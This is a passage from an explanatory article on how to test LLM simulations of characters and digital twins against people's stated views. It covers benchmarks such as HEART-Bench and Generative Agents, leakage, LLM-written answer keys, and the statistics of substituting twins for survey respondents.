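A model may recognise a novel and remember what happens, so Xu and colleagues excluded very popular books and replaced the names of people and places with placeholders. They also compared accuracy across books with different numbers of online reviews, including 30 books published after GPT-4's training data ended. Accuracy was clearly higher for books with more than 5,000 reviews. It was about the same for books with fewer reviews as for the new ones, so recall probably helped little with the less-reviewed books.

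That check applies only to the 2023 version of GPT-4. Later models may have been trained on the 30 new books, and perhaps on the test itself, which is public. Researchers still use LifeChoice, for example in *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (2026). *ACTOR* (2026), a newer test of what a novel's character will do next, tells the model to ignore its knowledge of the book. Because a model may not be able to do that, the test also includes a version with the book's identity removed.

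A chatbot that plays Valjean can legitimately use what the model learned about him in training, but success that relies on this knowledge doesn't show that the system works for a character like Rosa, who isn't in any model's training data. Choices are also indirect evidence of opinions, because authors sometimes make characters act against their beliefs or do something for the sake of the plot.

### Believable answers in the virtual town

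The 25 characters in *Generative Agents* had no published story to recall. After two simulated days, the researchers interviewed them using five questions of each of five kinds:

- **Self-knowledge**, such as describing a typical weekday.
- **Memory**, such as who is running for mayor.
- **Plans**, such as what they will be doing at 10 the next morning.
- **Reactions**, such as what they would do if their breakfast were burning.
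- **Reflections**, such as which recent acquaintance they would choose to spend time with.

Each of the 100 raters watched a replay of one character's life and could read everything in its memory store. They then ranked five answers to one question of each kind, from most to least believable. The researchers turned the rankings into ratings with TrueSkill, a system designed for ranking video-game players.

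| Source of the answers | Rating |
|---|---|
| Full system | 29.89 |
| Without reflections | 26.88 |
| Without reflections or plans | 25.64 |
| Human writers | 22.95 |
| Without any stored memories | 21.21 |

With TrueSkill's standard settings, these ratings imply the full system would beat the version without reflections about 69% of the time and the version without memories about 93% of the time. Stored memories made the answers more believable.

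The fourth row shows why believability is weaker evidence than accuracy. The human writers had watched the same replays and read the same memories, yet their answers did not rank significantly above those of a model with no memories. The writers were crowdworkers, and the study used them as a check on basic competence, not as experts. Still, the raters may have been rewarding fluent, detailed writing, which a language model produces whether or not the details are true.

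Some details in the characters' answers were false. Isabella knew that Sam was running for mayor, but she added that he would make an announcement the next day, which nobody had told her. Yuriko said that her neighbour Adam Smith had written *Wealth of Nations*, confusing him with the 18th-century economist. A rater who didn't search the memory store could easily find Isabella's answer more convincing because of the invented announcement.

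The same study also tested accuracy directly. The researchers asked the characters whether they knew one another and checked their answers against the memory store. Of 453 answers, 6 (1.3%) were made up. This is stronger evidence than the rankings, but it concerns acquaintances, which are much easier to look up than opinions.

### Eleven characters with a thousand memories each

HEART-Bench (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026, since revised) scores models against fixed answers. Its 11 characters are based on the Big Five, a standard set of personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Ten characters have one trait at an extreme, either 0.95 or 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the other has 0.50 on every trait. Each profile also includes an occupation, a description, the character's outlook and eight habits. Three researchers reviewed the profiles,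 and three profiles needed changes.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 then wrote 1,000 first-person memories for each character, covering ages 6 to 50. Automated checks screened the memories for problems such as repeated episodes or a child who reasons like an adult. Of the 11,000 memories, 8,991 passed the first time and 1,935 passed after automatic rewriting. People reviewed the remaining 74 and revised 71.

Clinical experts outlined 64 situations, which Claude Opus 4.6 expanded. In one, a classmate leaves a group's model of the solar system on a bus just before a presentation and begs the character to blame the cleaning staff. All the characters face the same situations, except for a few that don't suit them.

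To create the answer key, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each read a character's profile and relevant memories and wrote what the character would do. Three researchers in social cognitive science or neuroscience each chose the best response without knowing which model had written it. If they didn't all accept the same response unchanged, a senior professor decided and could edit or rewrite the response. This happened in about two thirds of cases. On average, the experts changed about 15% of the words. They discarded 31 pairs of character and situation, leaving 673 questions.

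The three wrong options in each question are the responses marked correct for other characters in the same situation. A separate panel of three experts later checked 176 questions without seeing the answer key. All three chose the option marked correct in 157 questions, and two of the three chose it in the other 19.

#### Scores

The models being tested don't see the profile. They get the character's occupation, the situation, the four options and, in the simplest setup, 30 retrieved memories, from which they have to work out the personality. Without memories, all 16 models scored between 24.5% and 29.1%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. These are some of the results with memories:

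| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 64.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51.4% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 46.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 33.0% |

None of the best models of December 2026 took part. Two more elaborate memory systems made no significant difference.

Four psychology undergraduates answered 150 of the questions, given the same memories as the models. They averaged 80.8%, compared with 64.0% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The students may have had a small advantage, because the right option in one question can appear as a wrong option in another, and people who see all the questions can use this to rule out answers. That seems unlikely to explain the whole 17-point gap.

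#### What goes wrong

One experiment in HEART-Bench roughly separates two causes of wrong answers, although the paper doesn't sort them by type. When Gemini 3.8 Flash received the profile as well as the memories, its accuracy on all 673 questions rose from 64.9% to 77.7%. With the memories alone, it got about 35 of every 100 questions wrong, and about 13 of those errors seem to come from failing to work out the personality. The other 22 remain even when the prompt describes the personality in full, either because the model applies the description badly or because it interprets the personality differently from the experts.

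Another experiment changed which memories the models saw. The table gives the average for all 16 models on 176 questions.

| Memories in the prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| This character's, retrieved for this situation | 42.6% |
| This character's, retrieved for another situation | 37.1% |
| This character's, chosen at random | 36.7% |
| Another character's, retrieved for this situation | 23.5% |

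Randomly chosen memories from the right character provide about two thirds of the improvement over guessing, so the models mostly use the memories to tell what kind of person the character is. This may be easier in HEART-Bench than elsewhere, because its memories were meant to include signs of the character's traits. Most of Rosa's remarks wouldn't reveal her temperament so clearly, and a model couldn't tell from her temperament whether she wants more turbines.

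HEART-Bench also measures something different from agreement. In one question, all four options have the character file a complaint with the housing bureau under their own name. The option marked correct for an introverted game developer is to politely decline to join forces with a neighbour and complain alone. The wrong options add a call for joint action, a moral lecture or some blame. A model could choose any of the four and still be right that the character supports complaining, so its score doesn't show what share of a character's opinions it would get right.

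### Staying in character

A longer answer can contradict itself and still look right on average. In *Spotting Out-of-Character Behavior*, Shin, Oh and colleagues (2025) give the example of two essays that GPT-4o wrote as someone who is neither extroverted nor introverted. One describes an uneventful day with a little company. The other swings between delight at seeing friends and a wish to be alone. A single score for each essay puts both in the middle, so both count as in character.

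Their method splits the text into sentences, has GPT-4o rate each one from 1 to 5 for the trait, and counts how many fall in the intended third of the scale. They tested 15 personas, with a high, neutral and low version of each of the five traits. "High" is always the more socially desirable end, so for neuroticism it means emotionally stable. The table shows the share of GPT-4o's sentences that were in character:

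| Level of the trait | Interview | Essay | Social media post |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 98% | 93% | 95% |
| Neutral | 40% | 22% | 19% |
| Low | 82% | 60% | 43% |

The interview questions refer directly to the trait, which may cue the model to stay in character. In posts, which lack that cue, the less flattering characters shift towards the desirable end of the trait. For the close-minded character, the share fell from 79% in interviews to 23% in posts. The same shift could make an invented Rosa sound more open to new turbines in conversation than her author intended.

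The low scores for neutral characters are harder to interpret. Someone who is neither extroverted nor introverted may well enjoy company in the morning and want to be alone by evening, but the method counts a sentence expressing either feeling as an error. People checked GPT-4o's ratings by deciding which of two sentences showed more of a trait, and they largely agreed with it. But agreement about the order of sentences doesn't show that GPT-4o sets the limits of "neutral" correctly.

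*Do LLMs Understand Personality?* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested models as judges of whether a reply in a dialogue fits a personality. In the easy groups, the alternative to the right personality was its exact opposite, such as disagreeable instead of agreeable. In the hard groups, the alternatives involved a different trait, such as extraversion. GPT-5.4 ranked the in-character case first in 97% of the easy groups but in at most 46.6% of the hard ones.

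Ties explain part of this drop, because the judges used a five-point scale and a tie for first place counted as a failure. Llama 3.1 succeeded in 3.9% of the hard groups, below the 33% expected from random scores without ties. When Li and colleagues compared the cases in pairs and counted ties as half right, GPT-5.4 scored 79%. Some of the hard cases are debatable, because a friendly reply can suit both an agreeable person and an outgoing one.

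Qwen2.5 was better at judging whether a reply was in character when it answered narrower questions. Li and colleagues had it assess the reply's purpose, tone toward the other person and wording separately, then averaged the probabilities that each was in character. This raised its score in the pairwise comparison on hard cases from 72% to 81%, slightly above GPT-5.4's score with ordinary prompting.

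### When models write, answer and judge

In many tests of invented characters, a language model also supplies the correct answer. *ArcANE* has a model invent a situation that isn't in the novel and describe how the character would typically behave in it during each phase of the story. In the study by Shin and colleagues, GPT-4o scores its own sentences. If one model writes the character, answers as the character and judges the answer, the three steps may agree only because they rest on the same assumptions. For example, a model that associates left-wing voters with support for letting 16-year-olds vote could write that view into Rosa's answer key, attribute it to her and then mark the attribution correct.

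An answer key written by a language model can inflate a score if the model being tested makes the same mistakes. Suppose a human author has decided whether the character Rosa would agree with each of 100 statements. The key matches the author on 80 of them, and the tested model matches the author on 70. If the key's mistakes and the model's are unrelated, the two will agree on about 62 statements, with both right on 56 and both wrong on 6. But if the model makes all 20 of the key's mistakes plus 10 of its own, they will agree on 90, and the model will score 90% even though it matches the author only 70% of the time.

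HEART-Bench could have favored Gemini models, which scored highest, because 497 of its 673 keyed responses began as drafts by Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers therefore compared questions by the source of the key. With memories in the prompt, the Gemini models led the others by 21.7 points when the key came from Gemini and by 18.0 points when it didn't. The 3.7-point difference could be chance (95% confidence interval −1.4 to 8.7). Even if there is a modest advantage, it would explain only part of the lead. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote all the memories but scored only 40.1%. The undergraduates matched 83% of the Gemini-based keys without seeing the profiles, so those keys can't depend only on assumptions peculiar to Gemini.

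The best remedy is an answer key written by people, as in LifeChoice, where the answers come from the plot. If models draft the key, people who haven't seen the drafts should at least answer a sample of the questions.

Using a judge from a different developer helps less than it might seem to. On HEART-Bench, the 16 models were right 44% of the time on average. If their choices had been unrelated, two models would have agreed on about 30% of the questions, but the average pair agreed on 52%. Part of the difference arises because some questions are easier than others, but the rest suggests that models from different developers share some assumptions. Agreement was higher within a family, reaching 78% for two Gemini models.

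Another safeguard is to keep the judge from seeing what the character did. In *ANIMASK* (2026), a model judge reads only a description of the character and the situation, then picks which of five kinds of action, from giving way to crossing a line, the description implies. This stops the judge from reinterpreting the character to fit the action, although it may still misread the description.

For a new character, the author can write down the character's views before the simulation starts and keep some of them out of the profile and memory store. The list should include views that go against type, like Rosa's on turbines, and statements that the author has deliberately given the character no view on. Otherwise a model could score well by giving every left-wing pensioner the same opinions.

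## How can attributions be checked against the person's own stated views?

An author can write down an invented character's views in advance, but a real person can simply answer the same statements as the model. The check then takes five steps:

1. Ask the person whether they agree with each test statement, before they see any attribution, and record the date. For an invented character, use the author's list.
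2. Keep these answers out of the prompt. Delete every entry in the memory store that restates one of them, and every entry dated after them.
3. Have two people read what is left of the store without seeing the answers or the attributions. They label each statement as supported (the entries point to agreement), contradicted (the entries point to disagreement) or silent (no entry bears on it).
4. Run the system on every statement, and run the empty-profile and demographics-only baselines on the same statements.
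5. Report the results for each label separately.

People should do the labelling in step 3, because models tend to treat too much as relevant. Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, asked which facts about a user should affect the reply to a new request. Three annotators each chose about 20% of the facts, while five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose 40% to 60%. The models agreed with one another more than they agreed with people, so a second model wouldn't have exposed the problem. The study tested choosing facts for a reply rather than finding evidence of an opinion, but a model with the same tendency would mark statements as supported when the person's stated views don't address them.

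*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), which predicted personality from people's writing, shows why step 4 includes the baselines. In many of its setups, the predictions stayed close to the population's typical scores or the model's own defaults, even when the average error was low. GPT-4 was the most convincing exception.

It also helps to compare a simulation's answers with both the person's answers and those of a simulation given no information about anyone. Park and colleagues did this for 200 participants, using Claude Opus 5.5. Simulations given only demographics matched the uninformed simulation 75% of the time and the person 61% of the time. Simulations given interviews and survey answers matched the uninformed simulation 64% of the time and the person 73% of the time.

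### Applying the steps to Rosa

Suppose Rosa is real and a tester questions her in November. She agrees that buses should stay public (S1) but disagrees with building more turbines (S2) and with letting 16-year-olds vote (S3). Her memory store has the three usual entries and a fourth from August (M4), in which she told a friend that there are already enough turbines out there.

M4 restates Rosa's answer to S2, so the tester deletes it. M1, her remark that turbines spoil the bay, can stay because it is evidence of her view but doesn't state it. The remaining material then supports S1, contradicts S2 and doesn't address S3, so the best answers are "agree", "disagree" and "no basis". Answering "disagree" to S3 would match Rosa's own answer but still count as a failure to abstain.

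Three statements are far too few to measure accuracy, since random yes-or-no guessing gets all three right one time in eight. Suppose the tester therefore asks 30 residents about eight statements each, with these invented results:

| Label | Statements | System | Demographics-only baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 120 | 93% right | 80% right |
| Contradicted | 40 | 55% right | 35% right |
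| Silent | 80 | abstains on 20% | abstains on 0% |

The system is right on 84% of the 160 statements with evidence, but on little more than half of the contradicted ones. Some of those errors may come from the record, because people don't always hold the view their earlier remarks suggest. Comparing the labellers' reading with the residents' answers is one way to check. If they match on 36 of the 40, a careful reader could have scored 90%.

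### How many statements are enough?

If a system is right on a share *p* of *n* statements, the 95% margin of error is roughly

$$\text{margin} = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For 55% accuracy on 40 contradicted statements, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.55 × 0.45 / 40), or about 15 points, so the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 70%. A margin of 10 points takes up to 96 statements and a margin of 5 points up to 385, so about 100 statements per label is a sensible minimum. Contradicted statements are often the hardest to collect, and the tester may have to look for views that are unusual for that type of person.

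The formula assumes that the answers are independent. But if the system misunderstands one resident's record, it may get several of that resident's statements wrong. With eight statements per resident and a correlation of 0.1 between the errors, 240 statements give only about as much information as 141 independent ones (240 / 1.7). Asking more residents fewer questions each gives a better estimate. Asking Rosa all 240 would only measure how well the system predicts Rosa.

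A system's lead over a baseline has its own margin of error, which depends on the statements that only one of the two gets right. If, out of 100 independent statements, only the system is right on 18 and only the baseline is right on 8, the system leads by 10 points with a margin of error of 9.8, which is barely distinguishable from no lead.

### When the answer is still in the store

If the tester had left M4 in the store, the system could have got S2 right by finding M4. This is called leakage, when information that gives away the answer stays in the prompt, so the test measures lookup instead of prediction.

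Park and colleagues looked for leakage by having GPT-4.1 compare every survey question with every interview question, which made 54,694 pairs. The model flagged 24 survey questions as near duplicates. Human reviewers confirmed these and found three more, two among pairs the model was unsure about and one in a sample of 500 pairs. The study left out these 27 questions.

Comparing questions doesn't catch every overlap, because people often answer one question while responding to another. For example, someone asked about their health might say they are too ill to work, which also answers a question about employment. The same screening found no duplicates among the survey questions, but when Claude Opus 5.5 read 200 participants' other survey answers, it judged that those answers already stated the one being predicted in 5.5% of cases. The tester should therefore compare each test statement with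 the stored entries as well as with the questions that prompted them.

Summaries can also leak the deleted view. If a model wrote Rosa's profile before the tester deleted M4, the profile may still include her opposition to new turbines. The tester should rebuild every summary and reflection from what remains in the store.

A stricter safeguard is to exclude the whole topic, so that the test doesn't depend on spotting every paraphrase. Park and colleagues did this for personality, removing all of a person's answers about a trait before predicting any of them. For S2, the tester would remove everything about turbines, energy and the bay:

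| Entries left in the store | Label for S2 | What a correct "disagree" shows |
|---|---|---|
| All, including M4 | Contradicted | The system can find a view she has stated |
| All except M4 | Contradicted | It can infer her view from a related remark |
| Only M2, the bus petition | Silent | It guessed correctly from general clues |

Excluding the topic from the record makes the test much harder, and a low score may mean only that the rest of the record contains nothing relevant. Reporting results with and without the exclusion shows how much the system depends on direct evidence.

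*From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) tested its system on 600 cases in which both the respondent and the product were unseen during development, scoring each against the person's answers from two survey waves. This protects well against leakage, but the test covered only one pricing task and no new topics.

Information can also leak from the model's training. *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?* (2026) had models rate real items and matched counterparts while playing people who knew little about them. For favourable items, a gap between the two ratings remained even when the prompt said the person had never heard of the item. According to the paper, only a comparison with uninformed people can show how large the gap should be. If a well-known company is building the turbines, a model could similarly attribute to Rosa a view of the company that comes from the model's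 training. Replacing the company's name with an invented one would test for this.

### Checking a single attribution

A good average score doesn't show whether a particular attribution is sound. To check one, the tester can require the system to cite the entries it relied on and have someone judge whether they imply the view. The tester can then delete those entries and ask the system again.

The second step takes judgement, because evidence varies in strength. In Park and colleagues' interviews, one participant said they rarely missed an election, so they very likely voted in 2016. Another said that "nobody should be able to dictate how you live your life", and the model used this to infer a view on school prayer. This is much weaker evidence, because the same principle could lead someone to support or oppose school prayer.

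Deleting the entry tests whether the answer depends on it. The possible results are:

| Does the cited entry imply the view? | Answer after deletion | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Changes | The attribution depends on relevant evidence |
| Yes | Stays the same | Other entries or the profile are enough to produce it |
| No | Changes | The system reads too much into the entry |
| No | Stays the same | The answer comes from something else, such as a stereotype |

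The entry a model cites may not have caused its answer, because the citation is generated text and nothing guarantees that it describes how the model reached the answer. For S1, a system might answer "agree" because Rosa votes for a left-wing party, then cite her petition because it fits. If the answer stays the same without the petition, the petition wasn't necessary. It may still have contributed, since either piece of evidence could be enough on its own.

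The same problem can make a deletion test miss important evidence. Suppose the system puts the chance that Rosa agrees with S2 at 33% with both M1 and M4 in the store, 35% with only one of them, and 75% with neither. Deleting them one at a time would suggest that neither matters. The tester should delete entries that make the same point together, and repeat the unchanged prompt as a control.

A system can also show how it uses evidence. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* specifies which survey answers enter a prediction, in what contexts, and whether they push it up or down. A simpler design uses one prompt to select the entries and a second prompt, which omits the profile, to answer from those entries alone. Unselected entries then can't directly affect the second answer, but the model's default opinions still can.

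### Checking what the system has inferred

These tests assume that the entries are true, but some may be inferences by a model. Zhang and colleagues checked such inferences by having Llama 3.3 70B extract lasting facts about users from chatbot conversations and asking three annotators to accept each fact, reject it or mark it uncertain. The annotators judged an additional 22% of the facts problematic when the conversations were real instead of synthetic, so tests on synthetic conversations probably make extraction look easier than it is.

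GPT-5.4 classified the annotators' reasons for doubt. In 54% of cases, the model had overgeneralised, for example by inferring from one translation request that the user was learning French. In 20%, nothing in the excerpt supported the inference. In 16%, the model had confused the content of a task with the user's life, for example by treating work experience in a fictional cover letter as the user's own. Calling Rosa a transport campaigner because she signed one petition would be an overgeneralisation.

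Zhang and colleagues also tested verifiers, models that check the inferred facts before a system uses them. The published accuracy, precision and recall imply that about 35 in every 100 facts were problematic. From those figures, one can work out how each verifier would do with 100 facts:

| Verifier | Problematic facts caught, of 35 | Sound facts wrongly flagged, of 65 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, annotators' instructions | 17 | 14 |
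| GPT-5.4, improved prompt | 34 | 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, annotators' instructions | 20 | 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, improved prompt | 33 | 36 |
| RoBERTa, trained on human judgements | 33 | 23 |

RoBERTa is a small language model from 2019, but training on human judgements gave it the best balance. False alarms do limited harm here because the system sends flagged facts back for revision instead of deleting them. In a small trial with 250 facts, revision raised the share that annotators accepted from 58% to over 90%. Some of that gain could come from vaguer wording, since "once asked for a French translation" is less likely to be wrong than "is learning French" but also less useful for prediction.

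The annotators judged whether the conversations supported each fact, but nobody asked the users whether it was true. A verifier trained on these judgements can therefore catch unsupported claims, but it can't confirm that a supported claim is correct. The annotators also agreed only modestly with each other, at 0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Another approach is to record the evidence for a profile while building it. In *Hierarchical Multi-Persona Induction from User Behavioral Logs*, Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026) start with records of searches, clicks and purchases. One model summarises each day's actions as short memories, and a second groups related memories into several personas per user. Each persona has a label, some descriptions and a list of the memories that support it.

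The second model was trained to produce groups whose memories resemble one another, labels that fit those memories, and descriptions that don't go beyond them. The personas were tested by ranking what each user might search for, click on or buy in the following week. The trained models, versions of Gemma 3 and Qwen3, produced better personas than larger models without this training, such as GPT-5.1, and their personas also predicted behaviour better.

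The supporting memories make such a persona easy to check and correct. However, language models judged whether the memories supported the labels. Behaviour is also ambiguous evidence of opinion. If Rosa searched for turbines five times, the searches would form a coherent group but wouldn't show whether she supported or opposed turbines.

### Views that change or conflict

If Rosa said in March that turbines spoil the bay and in October that a few more would do no harm, each remark may accurately reflect her view at the time. The store of her statements should keep both, with their dates. For a test in November, the October remark is usually better evidence, but the dates don't settle every conflict. In October she may have meant turbines far out at sea, or she may be undecided. A tester who scores the attribution against her answers from two dates can see whether an apparent error is a view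 she used to hold.

The simplest way to resolve a conflict is to ask Rosa. The system can show her the attribution and the entries behind it, and she can correct the view, explain what she meant or mark an entry as out of date. The system should save her correction as a new stated view, with the date. Corrections make poor test data, though, because people notice only some errors and may accept a plausible attribution without much thought. A tester should therefore get Rosa's own answer before showing her the attribution.

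A simulation that lets characters talk to one another also has to predict how their views change. *DEBATE* (Chuang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) compared simulated changes with those in real discussions among 2,788 people in the US, split into 697 groups of four. Each group discussed one of 107 controversial statements. Participants first rated their agreement privately from 1 to 6 and explained their rating. Over three rounds, they wrote short public posts and chatted with each of the other members in turn, then gave a final private rating.

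The researchers gave each digital twin its participant's demographics, first rating, explanation and first post. The twins then held the discussion among themselves. The researchers scored each twin by comparing its change of opinion with the participant's. If Rosa's rating moves from 2 to 3 and her twin's moves from 2 to 5, the error is 2 points.

The twins came to agree with one another too much. Among people, the spread of private opinions within a group fell by 0.10 points on average. Among twins running on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, it fell by 0.34. The twins also moved too readily towards their discussion partners' views. One participant distrusted the major news organisations and still called them "very biased" in the last round, but that participant's twin announced "a change of heart" and finished at the opposite end of the scale.

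After the model was trained on messages from other groups, spread fell by only 0.06, slightly less than it did among people, but the model still made errors in predicting how individuals changed. A simulated conversation is therefore weak evidence that Rosa has changed her mind, and a system should not store the conversation's outcome as one of her stated views.

### Repeatable but wrong

Running a system twice is cheap, and matching answers can look reassuring, but a program that always answers "agree" is perfectly repeatable.

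Jahn, Klinke, Guhl and Murr compared repeatability with accuracy in a survey about plant-based meat, according to *Consistently Wrong*, from a German research centre's blog (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026). They surveyed people in three weekly waves and generated 21 synthetic datasets with ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini. The simplest method, generating many respondents from a single prompt, had an average pass rate of 0.59 on their consistency checks. A method that first created varied personas and then expanded them into a larger sample had a rate of 0.86, close to the human samples' 0.87. But agreement with the human answers was below 0.50 for nearly all the synthetic samples.

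The same gap appears when a model simulates individuals rather than a population. Park and colleagues' interview simulations did poorly on the economic games, yet they repeated 89% of their choices in a second run, while the participants repeated 53% of theirs. Such consistency can even be a warning sign, because it makes the simulated person more certain than the real one.

### Can twins reduce the number of people who must be asked?

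Even if digital twins can't replace people, they might let a researcher survey fewer people. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (September 2026) calls this statistical substitutability. Twins have it for a given question if combining their predictions with a smaller number of human answers gives an estimate at least as precise as the full human sample would, without introducing bias.

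Suppose Rosa's council has a twin for each of 2,000 residents and asks 200 of the residents about turbines. The twins predict 70% support among the residents it didn't ask. Among the 200 it did ask, they predict 72%, but only 60% agree. The twins were 12 points too high where the council could check them, so it lowers the 70% to 58%. In general, the estimate is

$$\hat{\theta} = \lambda\,\bar{f}_{\text{not asked}} + \left(\bar{y}_{\text{asked}} - \lambda\,\bar{f}_{\text{asked}}\right),$$

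where *f̄* is the twins' average prediction, *ȳ* is the residents' average answer, and *λ* sets how much weight the twins get. With *λ* at 1 the estimate is 58%, and with *λ* at 0 the council ignores the twins and reports 60%.

The correction removes the twins' average error, but the estimate becomes more precise only if the twins also predict which residents differ from the average. If *ρ* is the correlation across people between predictions and answers, the greatest possible reduction in the estimate's variance is

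$$\frac{\rho^2}{1 + n/N},$$

where *n* is the number of people asked and *N* the number who have only a prediction. When *N* is very large, this is close to *ρ*². A correlation of 0.2 then saves at most 4% of the human answers, and a correlation of 0.5 saves 25%. Making up for a missing 10% takes a correlation of about 0.32.

The twins in the first test fell well short of that. The paper reconstructed 12 experiments from Twin-2K-500, using its original GPT-4.1-mini twins, and measured the correlation between the twins' answers and people's answers within each experimental condition. The median correlation was 0.028 and the highest was 0.260, which would reduce the number of human answers needed by at most 6.7%. In 500 simulated attempts per experiment, the twins never made up for a sample that was 10% too small.

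The twins could still reproduce an average effect. In one experiment on how the framing of a choice affects people, the standardised effect was 0.76 among people and 0.94 among twins, but the correlation between people and their twins was only 0.003. In the experiment with the highest correlation, the twins got the direction of the average effect wrong.

A second test asked how Democrats and Republicans think the other party sees them, a subject where the profile should help more. GPT-5.4 had the highest average correlation of six models, at 0.22, and no model reduced the variance by more than 6.9% in the comparison of older and newer versions. Adding more information about each person helped some models and hurt others. Human answers corrected the models' average errors much better. With 500 human answers, GPT-5.4's average distance from the original human results fell from 26 points to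 4.

Better-matched records might further reduce the number of human answers needed. Under the same formula, the correlation of 0.64 that Park and colleagues reported for their combined simulations would reduce it by up to 41%. The actual reduction would probably be smaller, because the correlation is for underlying attitudes, not the answers themselves. A researcher can estimate it in a pilot study by asking a few hundred people the new question and comparing their answers with their twins' predictions.
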